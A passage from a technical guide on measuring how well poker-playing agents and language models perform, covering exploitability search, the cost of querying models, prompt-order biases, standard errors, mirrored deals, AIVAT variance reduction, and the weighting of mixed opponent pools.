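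| Leduc poker | A2C | 2.39 | 2.23 | 93% |
| Liar's Dice | Random | 0.78 | 0.74 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | 0.79 | 0.77 | 97% |

The trained opponents found most of the exploitability in every case. By comparison, a near-equilibrium strategy computed with CFR+ won only 0.72 chips per hand from the A2C agent in Leduc, about 30% of the maximum. Timbers and colleagues also compared their method with local best response in limit hold'em. Against a player who always calls, the trained opponent found 69% of the exact exploitability, while local best response found 99% because its assumption about the agent's later actions happens to be correct. Against a random player, the trained opponent found 99% and local best response 65%. Evaluators should run both methods if they have the resources.

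Training an opponent in Leduc took 150 seconds, about five million times as long as the exact calculation, so training makes sense only where exact calculation is impossible. For chess and Go, Timbers and colleagues used 68 specialised processors for a day.

The search can also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's strength. In chess, the opponent learned to beat an early version of a program but not later ones. The researchers suspect that it never won a game against the later versions, so it had no wins to learn from. In Blotto, a game about dividing up resources, Kubíček and colleagues obtained negative exploitability for some strategies, so the trained opponent must have been too weak.

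A falling score is therefore ambiguous. Dewey and colleagues trained opponents against successive versions of Solly, their Liar's Poker agent. These opponents won about 1 unit per round from a very early version, but only about 0.25 from later ones. Solly almost certainly improved, since opponents trained by the same method won less against it, but the best possible opponent could still win much more than 0.25.

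Timbers and colleagues point out that how much training an opponent needs is also informative. A weakness that takes a few minutes to find is a bigger practical problem than an equally damaging one that takes a week.

### What makes language models harder to test

Exact calculation, local best response and the method from Timbers and colleagues all need the agent's action probabilities. An opponent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning needs only the results of play, but it may have to play the agent a very large number of times. If a model answers without reasoning first, anyone with access to its weights can directly read the probability it gives each possible next word. A model that reasons first may choose different actions on different attempts. To estimate its probabilities, an evaluator has to ask the same question many times, count the answers and pay for every query.

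The probabilities also depend on details that have nothing to do with the game. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six recent models on matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by not matching. Each model faced 12 versions of the prompt, with different letters for the two actions and different listing orders. When the payoffs are symmetrical, equilibrium play chooses each action half the time. In that version of the game, Gemma 4, reasoning before it answered as the matching player, chose the first action listed in all 1,440 replies. It still chose each action half the time overall, because Foster had listed each one first equally often.

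An opponent who knew the listing order would win every round against Gemma 4, but an evaluator who pooled the replies would calculate an exploitability of zero. To avoid this mistake, the evaluator has to calculate exploitability separately for each prompt, for each temperature setting, and for replies with and without prior reasoning.

The description of a game also affects how models play it. *Failure to Mix* (2025) gave models nearly the same game in a more elaborate setting. They were much less likely to consider the game-theoretic solution and instead tried to guess what the other player was thinking, with erratic results.

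A tool that supplies random numbers can help with some of these problems. When Foster told models to choose an action with a stated probability, none did so reliably on its own, even with a record of its earlier choices. They came much closer with the tool. But most models remained exploitable in the game itself because they chose the wrong probabilities. A model with such a tool is also a different agent from the model alone, so it needs a separate test.

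The search grows most when the model remembers earlier hands, because it may play differently after every possible history. A hand of Leduc poker can play out in 5,520 ways, counting the different deals. If both players' cards are revealed afterwards, as in Game Arena, the 936 situations in the first hand become about 5 million in the second. Unless the evaluator fixes one history, such as an empty one, the practical choice is to train an opponent over whole sessions and accept a lower bound on exploitability.

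### How many queries Leduc poker would take

Suppose an evaluator wants to measure the exploitability of a language model in Leduc poker, with one fixed prompt and no memory. Foster's sample sizes indicate roughly how much work this takes. With 120 replies, the margin of error on a probability near one half is about 9 percentage points, and with 480 it is about 4.5.

| Method | Queries per situation | Total queries |
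|---|---|---|
| Read the probabilities directly, no reasoning | 1 | 936 |
| Sample to within 9 points | 120 | 112,320 |
| Sample to within 4.5 points | 480 | 449,280 |

In the benchmark from Provost and colleagues, GPT-5.4 cost $1,915 for 5,000 hands of hold'em. If each hand involved about three decisions, each query cost about 13 cents. At that price, the two sampled versions would cost roughly $14,000 and $57,000. Leduc is simpler, so its queries would probably need less reasoning and cost less.

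Suits make no difference in Leduc, so an evaluator who ignored them would have only 288 situations to test. But suits might still affect a language model's choices. Nemotron, one of Foster's models, chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labelled Z than when it was labelled W, when answering without reasoning. It would be safer to test a few situations with different suits before merging the rest that differ only by suit.

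High precision may not be necessary to find serious weaknesses. The Kuhn agent that bluffed with half of its jacks was off by 17 percentage points in one situation, which cost it only 1/36 of an ante per hand. An evaluator could take a small sample in every situation, then sample more in those that affect the result most.

In hold'em, even local best response takes many queries to the model. On the river, seven cards are visible to the search program, so the agent could hold any of 990 pairs, and the search requires the model's action probabilities for each one. Lisý and Bowling showed that rough estimates can be enough. Against one poker program, they estimated the probabilities from ten samples per situation and still won 1,981 mbb/hand. With ten samples for each pair, a single river decision would take 9,900 queries and cost well over $1,000 at the same price. The winnings remain a valid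 lower bound on exploitability as long as the agent's real action comes from a separate sample, because errors in the estimated range can only make the search play worse.

It might take less compute to train a small network to imitate the language model, then search for an opponent that beats the imitation. That opponent would still have to be tested against the real model, because it might exploit errors in the imitation. Lanctot and colleagues trained a network to predict the moves of each of their rock-paper-scissors bots. Its accuracy for the competition entries ranged from 48% to 94%, which shows that imitation can work well for some players.

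### Opponents built to beat language models

A few researchers have built opponents for particular language models, mostly in games much simpler than poker. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had versions of Llama 3.1 play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read their probabilities. Before each throw, the program found the model's most likely move and played the move that beats it. Each model played 500 games of ten throws.

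| Model | Throws won | Throws lost | Net loss per 100 throws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, base | 34.4% | 49.4% | 15.0 |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 17.0% | 67.1% | 50.1 |
| Llama 8B, base | 26.3% | 47.9% | 21.6 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 20.9% | 57.8% | 36.9 |

A truly random player would lose nothing on average. The base models have learned only to predict text, and further training to follow instructions made the other models much more predictable. The larger instruction-tuned model was also easier to beat than the smaller one, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to exploit.

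These losses are lower bounds, because the program considers only the next throw. West and Potts found that the instruction-tuned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. A better opponent might sometimes lose a throw on purpose to make the model's next throws easier to predict.

Foster's results allow a similar calculation for newer models. In one version of the game, matching on the action called Top pays the first player eight times the base prize, while matching on the other action pays twice the base prize. In equilibrium, the first player still chooses Top half the time, but all six models chose it in 95% to 99.7% of replies when they reasoned first. With a base prize of $10, the first player would earn an average of $18.75 in equilibrium. The models would earn only $10.03 to $10.50 against an opponent who knew their habit and always chose the other action.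 The game isn't zero-sum, so this loss is not exploitability as defined here, but it reflects the same kind of weakness.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) also trained one language model against another. Qwen-2.5-7B learned to maximise its own reward in a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split, against a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, that stayed fixed. Qwen did badly at first, but began to exploit the larger model after about 50 training steps, and the gap kept widening. Training against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. This game isn't zero-sum either, but the method would carry over directly to poker.

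A quicker approach is to ask a model for its whole strategy at once. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) gives models a payoff table, asks for both players' probabilities, and calculates exactly how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. This needs only one query per game and would be easy to try with the 12 probabilities of Kuhn poker. But it measures whether a model can solve the game, and a model that writes down the right probabilities may still play differently. Foster cites a 2025 study by Silva in which models stated the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors correctly and then failed to play it.

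None of these studies gives the exploitability of a language model in poker. The losses to CFR+ that Dai and colleagues report for Leduc are lower bounds on it, but they may be very loose, since CFR+ won only 30% of the maximum possible from the A2C agent in the same game. Leduc is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, so the main obstacle is the cost of querying the model.

### Why the highest of many results is too high

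A weak search makes exploitability look too low. Picking the best of many noisy results makes it look too high, because the top score was probably raised by luck.

For example, the uniform random player in rock-paper-scissors has a true exploitability of zero, but Lanctot and colleagues measured a within-pool exploitability of 9.31 throws per episode. They attribute this to taking the maximum over noisy estimates and to the computer's random numbers not being truly random.

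Luck alone would produce an error of about this size. In an episode of 1,000 throws, the random player's score has a standard deviation of about 26. Lanctot and colleagues averaged the last 50 evaluations against each bot. If each evaluation was one episode, the standard error for each bot is about 3.7. The highest of 43 such results is typically about 2.2 standard errors, or 8 throws, above the true average.

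Playing more games reduces the error. Averaging 1,000 episodes per opponent for an almost identical random bot gave a within-pool exploitability of only 1.2. But some bias always remains, and it grows with the number of opponents.

Using separate games to choose the opponent and to measure it removes this bias. The evaluator first plays every opponent in the pool against the agent and picks the one that wins the most. That opponent then plays a fresh set of games against the agent, and only these count, so its luck in the first set doesn't affect the result. For the random player, the fresh result would be zero on average and negative about half the time. The evaluator should report negative results too, because discarding them would bring the bias back.

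The same precaution applies to trained opponents. An evaluator might train ten opponents, or save copies of one at many stages of training, and keep the one that scores best. If ten opponents are equally good and each result has a standard error of 3 bb/100, the top scorer will look, on average, about 4.6 bb/100 better than it is.

Exact calculation has this problem too when the probabilities come from samples. Suppose an evaluator asks a perfectly random rock-paper-scissors player for 120 throws. By chance, one option will come up a little too often, and the best response to the sample will seem to win about 0.08 per throw. With 480 throws, it will still seem to win about 0.04. In Leduc poker, the calculation would pick out chance patterns like these across 936 situations. The evaluator should therefore use the samples only to find the best response and then have it play new hands against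 the model itself.

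## How much of a result is luck: sample size, seeds, seats and variance reduction

Exact calculation removes luck, but it only works for very small games. In hold'em, the agent has to play actual hands, and it can lose its whole stack to a single unlucky card. How much luck distorts the final result depends on how much results vary from hand to hand and how many hands the agent plays.

### The standard error of return

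Suppose an evaluator splits a match into blocks of 100 hands and records how many big blinds the agent wins in each block. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of these totals, which measures how widely they spread around their average. After $N$ independent hands,

$$\text{standard error of return}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{N/100}}.$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured return and the true one. The measured return is within 1.96 standard errors of the true return about 95% of the time, and earlier sections call this distance the "margin of error". If $s$ is 100 big blinds, 10,000 hands give a standard error of 10 bb/100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many hands.

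For heads-up play, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *AIVAT*, had a program play itself for a million hands with stacks of 100 big blinds. The result of a single hand had a standard deviation of 13 big blinds. The standard deviation of a total grows with the square root of the number of hands, so $s$ is about 130 big blinds over 100 hands. For six-player tables, Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, report that Pluribus's result against professionals had a standard error of 88 mbb/hand over 10,000 hands, which implies that $s$ is about 88.

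| Hands | Standard error if $s$ = 100 | Heads-up ($s$ = 130) | Six players ($s$ = 88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 130 | 88 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 41 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 13 | 8.8 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

A strong professional wins around 5 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). A heads-up match needs about 260,000 hands to reduce the margin of error to 5 bb/100. At that length, a player with a true return of 5 bb/100 has an even chance of a statistically significant result. An 80% chance requires twice as many hands.

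In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico and won by a little over 9 bb/100. Burch and colleagues note that poker professionals consider such a margin huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. With $s$ at 130, the formula gives a standard error of 4.6, so the margin was about two standard errors.

The spread also depends on the stacks and on how the agents play. In 2016, the program DeepStack played 44,852 heads-up hands against 33 professionals. Schmid's margin of error for its winnings implies that $s$ was about 240. In Game Arena, the published intervals imply a spread of roughly 90 for Gemini 3 Pro and 260 for Grok 4, which re-raised far more often. Grok 4 would have to play about nine times as many hands as Gemini 3 Pro for its return to be measured as precisely.

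Some published margins of error look too narrow. *Playing the Player* (2025) reports that a poker bot's results in 10,000-hand segments of a trial fluctuated by up to 18 bb/100, which luck could easily cause. It gives the full result, from about 64,000 hands, an accuracy of roughly ±2 bb/100. Even if that is one standard error and not a 95% margin, $s$ would have to be about 50, well below any of the figures above.

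### From 100 hands to 150,000

*Implicit Strategic Optimization* reports six-player results from 10,000 hands. It describes them as averaged "with standard errors across multiple seeds and seating permutations" but doesn't print the standard errors. If the spread was similar to that in the Pluribus match, each return has a standard error of about 8.8 bb/100.

If the spread of results is the same as in the Pluribus match, ISO-LLM's return of +15.8 has a 95% interval from about −1 to +33. None of the returns in the paper's main table clearly differs from zero. The difference between two independent results is more uncertain than either result alone, with a standard error here of about 12.4 bb/100, so the gap of 10.2 bb/100 between ISO-LLM and PPO is less than one standard error. Even the widest gap in the table, 24 bb/100 between ISO-LLM and GPT-4o, is just short of statistical significance.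 The real spread could be larger or smaller.

An appendix to the same paper contains a much smaller test, in which nine language models each played 100 heads-up hands against Slumbot. In a column headed "vs. Slumbot", Qwen3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, scored +2.785 big blinds per hand, while GPT-5 scored only +0.12. Qwen3-1.7B's score equals 278.5 bb/100, or 14 times the margin by which GTO Wizard AI beat the same program.

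Over 100 hands, the tiny model's lead is 279 big blinds, so two or three all-in hands could account for it. The standard error is about 1.3 big blinds per hand using Burch and colleagues' spread and 2.4 using DeepStack's. The highest of nine scores is also likely to be lucky. If nine players who truly broke even against Slumbot each played 100 hands, the luckiest would finish ahead by an average of between 1.9 and 3.5 big blinds per hand. The tiny model's score of 2.785 is in the middle of that range.

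Qwen3-1.7B's figure in the "vs. Slumbot" column may not represent a win. Another column gives the model's average return as −3.52 big blinds per hand, and the paper defines neither column. The "vs. Slumbot" column might compare the model's winnings with what Slumbot would have won with the same cards. That would fit the neighbouring columns, which give the share of hands in which each model did "better", "worse" or the "same". If so, Qwen3-1.7B lost 352 big blinds per 100 hands in chips. The software also had to supply a default action for 37 of the model's 286 decisions.

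GTO Wizard AI's match against Slumbot lasted 1,500 times as long, and GTO Wizard AI won by 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues don't define the "±", but this hardly matters here because the lead is 4.7 standard errors if 4.1 is one standard error, and more than nine if it is a 95% margin.

### Why win rate settles faster

In an earlier example, an agent gained 0.3 big blinds per ordinary hand and lost its stack of 100 big blinds once in every 200 hands. Over 10,000 hands it loses about 50 stacks, give or take 7. Return depends heavily on the number of these rare, large losses, so a difference of 7 changes it by 7 bb/100 but changes the win rate by at most 0.07 percentage points.

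Detecting the gap in return takes far more hands than detecting the gap in win rate. PPO won 25% of its hands and ISO-LLM won 22%. If those are the true win rates, about 1,500 hands per agent would be enough for the gap to exceed its margin of error. The gap in return, 10.2 bb/100, would require about 57,000 hands per agent.

After a few thousand hands, a leaderboard of hands won already looks stable, and a second run will probably put the agents in the same order, while a leaderboard of returns may still change completely. But the stable order reflects only how often each agent wins a hand, so it could put an agent that loses money in first place. An evaluator who can run only a few thousand hands would do better to report return with a wide interval, and use win rate to help explain how the agent plays.

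The advantage disappears when wins are counted per match. A 100-hand match gives one win or loss, so 20,000 hands give only 200 results.

### Seeds, prompts and versions

More hands reduce only some kinds of uncertainty. If the evaluator repeated the whole experiment, several other things could change too:

| What varies | Example | How to average over it |
|---|---|---|
| Deals | One agent gets more aces | Play more hands, mirror the deals or use AIVAT |
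| Seats | One agent always acts just after the weakest player | Rotate the seats and change the neighbours |
| Sampled actions | The same model folds once and calls once with the same cards | Play the same deals several times |
| Training seed | A second training run produces a more cautious agent | Train the agent several times |
| Prompt | The model prefers whichever action comes first in the list | Use several wordings and orders |
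| Model version | The provider updates the model during the test | Record the version and date, and repeat the test |

Training seeds are the easiest to overlook because each run is expensive. Suppose a training method produces agents whose true returns differ from run to run with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the evaluator trains $R$ agents and plays $N$ hands in total, divided equally between them, the standard error for the method is

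$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{R}+\frac{s^2}{N/100}}.$$

Playing more hands shrinks only the second term. With $\sigma$ at 6 bb/100 and $s$ at 88, a million hands from a single training run give a standard error of 6.1 bb/100. Five runs of 20,000 hands each use a tenth as many hands in total and reduce the standard error to 3.9. A single run also gives no estimate of $\sigma$, so the evaluator would report only the second term, a standard error of 0.9.

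Whether the training seed matters depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know how well GPT-5.2 plays needs to test only GPT-5.2, since nobody will use the model that a different seed would have produced. But a claim that one training method is better than another covers all the agents each method might produce. When Xia and colleagues replaced the strategic reward with a win/loss reward, return fell by 9 bb/100. To attribute the drop to the change in reward, they would need several training runs with each reward. They mention multiple seeds but don't explain whether these are training seeds or only fix the deals.

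The same formula applies to prompts, with $\sigma$ as the spread between wordings. Foster had to test both listing orders to discover that Gemma 4 was choosing by position. Even a million rounds with only one order would not have shown it.

### Hands that depend on each other

The formula for the standard error assumes that the results of different hands are independent. This is reasonable when a model sees only the current hand, but Game Arena's models have access to up to 99 earlier hands. A model might see an unusual bluff on hand 15, conclude that its opponent bluffs constantly, and call too often for the rest of the episode. That one bluff would then affect the results of the remaining 85 hands, so they would not be independent.

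Small correlations have a large effect. If two hands in the same 100-hand episode have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

$$1+99\rho.$$

A correlation of just 0.01 doubles it, so 180,000 hands would be only as informative as 90,000 independent ones.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues handle this with a block bootstrap, which treats each episode as one unit. It works like this:

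1. List all of a model's episodes. With 180,000 hands, there are 1,800.
2. Draw 1,800 episodes at random from this list. Some will come up several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the model's return from the episodes drawn, using all 100 hands from each.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the calculated returns is the 95% interval.

Resampling whole episodes preserves any dependence between hands in the same episode. If the evaluator drew individual hands instead, the interval would usually be too narrow. Singla and colleagues similarly calculate their intervals from 50 complete tournaments rather than from individual hands.

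Game Arena also links episodes in pairs by using each sequence of cards twice, with the models swapping seats. A model's good luck in one episode tends to be bad luck in the other, so the luck partly cancels out when the results are combined. The bootstrap should resample the two episodes together so that the intervals fully reflect this. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues mention only resampling episodes. If they drew the two separately, their intervals are probably slightly too wide, which is safer than too narrow.

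An interval like this accounts only for luck within the experiment as designed. The opponents, the prompt and the version of each model stayed the same throughout, so the interval doesn't show how much the result depends on them.

### Rotating seats and mirroring deals

Swapping seats can remove the advantage of a better seat, but playing more hands can't. In Kuhn poker, for example, the second player gains 1/18 of an ante per hand.

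At a six-player table, rotating the dealer button gives every player each betting position equally often, but everyone keeps the same neighbours. An agent that always acts just after a reckless player has a lasting advantage because it sees what that player does before deciding. The evaluator therefore has to change the seating order as well.

Mirrored deals also give both agents the same cards. An example from Kuhn poker shows why this helps. Agent 1, which always bets and calls, plays the tight player, which puts in a second chip only with a king. The table shows Agent 1's result, in antes, with each of the two cards in a deal.

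| Cards dealt | Agent 1 has the lower card | Agent 1 has the higher card | Average of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack and queen | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Jack and king | −2 | +1 | −½ |
| Queen and king | −2 | +1 | −½ |

Agent 1 breaks even on average. When the two cards dealt are a queen and a king, it wins 1 ante if it gets the king and loses 2 if it gets the queen. Playing the deal from both sides removes that luck. The remaining result comes from how the two players behave, since the tight player folds its queen to a bet, while Agent 1 calls with its queen and loses to the king.

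The variance of a single hand is 2, so the average of two unrelated hands has a variance of 1. The average of a mirrored pair has a variance of ½, so mirroring reduces variance as much as playing twice as many hands.

In hold'em the benefit is usually smaller, because the two hands soon diverge. In the sample hand at the start, GPT-5 mini lost 20 chips with two tens after Sonnet's queen and four made two pair. In the mirrored hand, GPT-5 mini would have the queen and four in the big blind. If it folded to a raise before the flop, it would lose 2 more chips, for a total of 22 over the two hands. Much of that loss would still be bad luck, because the flop that helped Sonnet in the first hand would never be dealt in the second.

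Memory and random choices make mirrored hands diverge further. By hand 60, each model's estimate of how its opponent plays may differ between the two episodes, so it would play the same cards differently. Schmid describes the improvement from mirroring as modest and points out that each pair of hands counts as only one measurement.

The agents must also not recognise the cards when a deal is repeated. Game Arena plays the two versions as separate episodes, so a model has no memory of one while playing the other. People can't choose to forget a deal, so in the Claudico match, and in a later one against a program called Libratus, the human players worked in pairs, sitting in different rooms and playing opposite sides of the same deals. Full mirroring also becomes impractical at larger tables, since six players can be seated in 720 ways.

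### How AIVAT removes luck

AIVAT, short for "action-informed value assessment tool", removes more luck than mirroring, but it needs to know exactly how at least one player chooses its actions. In the benchmark from Provost and colleagues, that player is GTO Wizard AI. The method replaces the chips won in each hand with an adjusted score, in three steps:

1. **Average over private hands.** The known player could have held other cards and still acted the same way. AIVAT works out how likely each of those hands is and averages the result over all of them. The other player couldn't see the cards, so it would have done the same thing each time.
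2. **Correct for chance.** For each card dealt, AIVAT adds the estimated value of the situation before the card and subtracts the estimated value after it. A lucky card therefore lowers the score.
3. **Correct for the known player's actions.** AIVAT does the same for each action that the known player chose at random. If it happened to make a choice that helped its opponent, the opponent's score goes down.

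Kuhn poker is small enough to follow this by hand. Suppose the agent acts first with a queen, and the known opponent follows the equilibrium strategy from the earlier example. The agent checks, the opponent bets, the agent calls, and the opponent turns over a jack. The agent has caught a bluff and won 2 antes.

| Step | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won | | +2 |
| Average over the opponent's possible cards | −3 | −1 |
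| Correct for the opponent's bet | +2/3 | −1/3 |
| Correct for the agent's queen | +5/18 | −1/18 |

The opponent bets every king and a third of its jacks, so when it bets it has a king three times in four, and the agent's call loses 1 ante on average. The bet was also bad luck for the agent. It lowered the average value of the agent's queen from −1/3 to −1, so AIVAT adds back 2/3. A queen in the first seat is also slightly worse than an average card. The seat is worth −1/18 before the deal and −1/3 with a queen, so AIVAT adds another 5/18.

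The final score of −1/18 is what a player in the first seat earns on average against this opponent if it makes no value mistakes. The score would still have been −1/18 if the opponent had held the king or checked, or if the agent had folded.

A mistake does change the AIVAT score. Suppose the agent bets the queen instead, and the opponent folds a jack. The agent wins 1 ante, but the same steps give it a score of −2/9. This is 1/6 of an ante lower than its score without the mistake, which is exactly what betting the queen costs in this seat.

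### Why the corrections don't introduce bias

These scores were exact because the value estimates were exact. In hold'em the estimates are only approximate, but AIVAT is still unbiased, meaning that over the long run the adjusted scores have the same average as the chips won or lost.

Each correction is an expected value minus the actual value. If the probabilities are right, the average correction is zero, however bad the value estimates are. Suppose the evaluator assigned the queen absurd values of +5 antes after a bet and 0 after a check. The opponent bets two times in three, so the expected value before its action would be 10/3. The correction would be −5/3 after a bet and +10/3 after a check. Bets are twice as common as checks, so the corrections average to zero.

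Poor estimates just remove less luck. Burch and colleagues point out that an agent also can't raise its average score by adapting its play to the method.

The table shows how much they saved in heads-up hold'em using value estimates from a heavily simplified version of the game:

| Method | Standard deviation of one hand (big blinds) | Hands needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 13.0 | 100% |
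| Correcting for cards only | 10.6 | 67% |
| Correcting for cards and averaging over private hands | 8.0 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 4.0 | 10% |

More accurate value estimates reduce the number of hands needed. Against the professionals, DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/hand measured in chips and 486 ± 40 after adjustment with AIVAT, where "±" is the 95% margin. Shrinking the margin by the same factor of 5.5 without AIVAT would have taken about 30 times as many hands. The value estimates came from DeepStack's own calculations during play.

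Provost and colleagues say variance reduction cuts the number of hands needed in the GTO Wizard benchmark tenfold, while Li and colleagues put the reduction at about thirtyfold. GPT-5.4's adjusted results have a spread of 26 big blinds per 100 hands. If the unadjusted spread was 130, the reduction was 25-fold, because the number of hands needed grows with the square of the spread, so the higher figure may be closer for that model. Li and colleagues calculate that playing 150,000 hands instead of 5,000 would cost between $10,500 and $45,000 for each model or set-up tested.

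AIVAT needs the known player's action probabilities for every hand that player might have held. GTO Wizard AI can calculate these, but collecting them from a language model takes about as much computation as it does for local best response. When two language models play each other, as in Game Arena, the evaluator can normally correct only for luck in the cards, so Game Arena relies on mirrored deals and a very large number of hands.

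### Pluribus: a loss that became a win

In the Pluribus match, the correction changed the sign of the result. Pluribus lost chips to the elite professionals, but its corrected return was 4.8 bb/100, the figure given in an earlier section.

| Pluribus over 10,000 hands | Return (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | −7.0 | 8.8 |
| AIVAT | +4.8 | 2.5 |

Both figures can be correct. The loss in chips is less than one standard error, so it is weak evidence of how well Pluribus played. The adjusted figure is more precise and, at 1.9 standard errors above zero, suggests a win, though not conclusively. In a one-sided test, a break-even player would do at least this well by luck about 3% of the time. A two-sided 95% interval just includes zero.

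A correction that can turn a loss into a win needs to be one that everyone can trust, and Kim and Sandholm show how an evaluator could abuse AIVAT. The proof that AIVAT is unbiased allows any value estimates, but it assumes that the evaluator chose them without looking at the results. Kim and Sandholm deliberately violated this assumption by fitting the estimates to the hands that Pluribus and the professionals had already played.

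They first looked for the estimates that gave the smallest variance. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. Next, they fitted separate estimates to get the conclusions they wanted, and "proved" from the same hands, with overwhelming statistical confidence, that every player had won and that every player had lost. With enough adjustable numbers, the corrections could fit the luck in those particular hands.

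Kim and Sandholm know of no published result that relied on this trick, and they stress that the original Pluribus analysis was correct. They propose fixing the value estimates before anyone sees the evaluation data. An evaluator could publish the estimates before the match so that others can check that they didn't change.

They also propose calculating how uncertain each hand's adjusted score is and giving uncertain hands less weight, because some value estimates are more reliable than others. In their experiment, this cut the standard error from 9.9 to 7.5 bb/100, which corresponds to needing 43% fewer hands for the same precision.

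Kim and Sandholm didn't have Pluribus's strategy, so they could correct only for the cards, and they trained their value estimates on few hands. Without the weighting, their method did worse than counting chips, which has a standard error of 8.8. With the weighting, it needs about 27% fewer hands than counting chips. The weights can introduce bias if hands with uncertain scores tend to have better or worse results than others, but Kim and Sandholm estimate this bias at only about 0.3 bb/100 in this case. It would be useful to test the method with full AIVAT and a known strategy.

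### Is GPT-5.3 better than GPT-5.4?

GPT-5.3 came first in the benchmark from Provost and colleagues, with −16.0 bb/100, and GPT-5.4 came second with −17.8, both using extra-high reasoning. The table shows how AIVAT produced these figures.

| Return after each step (bb/100) | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won | −26.3 | +29.1 |
| Average over GTO Wizard AI's possible hands | −26.0 | +5.5 |
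| Correct for cards | −14.6 | −4.1 |
| Correct for GTO Wizard AI's actions | −16.0 | −17.8 |
| Standard error of the final figure | 3.0 | 3.7 |

In chips, GPT-5.4 did 55 bb/100 better than GPT-5.3. After the corrections, it did slightly worse. To test whether the remaining difference of 1.8 is real, an evaluator combines the two standard errors:

$$\sqrt{3.04^2+3.71^2}\approx4.8,\qquad \frac{1.8}{4.8}\approx0.4.$$

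The difference is 0.4 standard errors, so the test can't show which model is better. The true gap could plausibly be anything from 11 bb/100 in GPT-5.3's favour to 8 bb/100 in GPT-5.4's. If the true gap is 1.8 bb/100, each model would have to play about 136,000 hands to have a 50% chance of a significant result. At the benchmark's prices, that would cost around $80,000.

GPT-5.3's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 isn't significant either, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is significant, at almost four standard errors.

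The "±" in the benchmark's main results table has two meanings, which makes these comparisons easy to misread. The caption describes it as a standard deviation, but for the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 family it matches the standard errors in the appendix. For the other models it is about 1.96 times the standard error, which makes it a 95% margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, is listed as −20.4 ± 8.6, but its standard error is 4.4. Its result looks almost three times as uncertain as GPT-5.3's, which is listed with ± 3, but it is only about one and a half times as uncertain.

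Other papers use "±" for the spread between tables or training runs, so authors need to define it each time and give the number of hands. In DeepStack's result of 492 ± 220, the 220 is a 95% margin, which puts the result more than four standard errors above zero. If 220 were the standard error, the result would be only a little over two standard errors above zero.

Two models can be compared more precisely if they play the same deals against the same opponent. The evaluator takes the difference between their results on each deal and calculates the standard error of those differences. If the two models' results are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the number of hands needed for the same precision. The gain is smaller after AIVAT, which has already removed much of the luck that the models would share.

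### Many comparisons and early stopping

When two models are equally good, a 5% significance test will still show a difference one time in 20. Game Arena's ten models form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still appear to differ significantly. The 14 language models in the GTO Wizard benchmark form 91 pairs, which would produce four or five false differences.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 45 pairs, a difference has to reach about 3.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. This is strict, but an evaluator who cares about only one or two comparisons can use a much lower threshold by naming them in advance.

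Checking results during a match causes a similar problem. If two agents are equally good and the evaluator tests the result ten times at regular intervals, stopping as soon as it is significant, the chance of wrongly declaring a winner rises from 5% to about 19%. With enough checks, a false winner is almost certain to appear. Evaluators of language models have a reason to stop once the answer seems clear, because every hand costs money.

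One safe option is to choose the number of hands in advance and ignore the result until the end. Another is a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every hand. The intervals are wide enough that, 95% of the time, all of them contain the true return, so the evaluator can check the result as often as desired and stop at any point. Each interval is wider than it would be if the number of hands had been fixed in advance, but a one-sided match can end much sooner. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) combines confidence sequences with AIVAT.

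Game Arena may soon need something similar. It currently gives every pair the same 20,000 hands, which is more than enough for GPT-5.2 against GPT-5 mini but may be too few for o3 against Grok 4. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues want to build a scheduler that gives more games to close pairs. The number of hands each pair plays would then depend partly on the results, which ordinary intervals don't account for.

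## Combining and reporting the metrics for a mixed pool of opponents

An agent's return against a pool of opponents is a weighted average. If $R_b$ is its return against opponent $b$, and $w_b$ is that opponent's share of the pool, then

$$\text{return}=\sum_b w_b R_b.$$

The agent's play affects only the $R_b$. The evaluator chooses the weights, and can change them without meaning to by adding one more entrant.

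### How one copy can change the winner

Suppose the three Kuhn poker agents and the tight player all play each other. Agent 1 always bets and calls, Agent 2 bets often but calls only with a king, Agent 3 plays an equilibrium strategy, and the tight player puts in a second chip only with a king. The table gives each row player's exact average result, in antes per 36 hands.

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against tight | Total |
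|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | | +6 | −4 | 0 | +2 |
| Agent 2 | −6 | | −3 | +9 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | +4 | +3 | | 0 | **+7** |
| Tight player | 0 | −9 | 0 | | −9 |

Agent 3 comes first and Agent 2 third. If a second tight player joins the pool and nobody changes how they play, Agent 2 wins another 9 antes, which raises its total to 9 and puts it in first place. Agents 1 and 3 break even against the new player and stay at 2 and 7.

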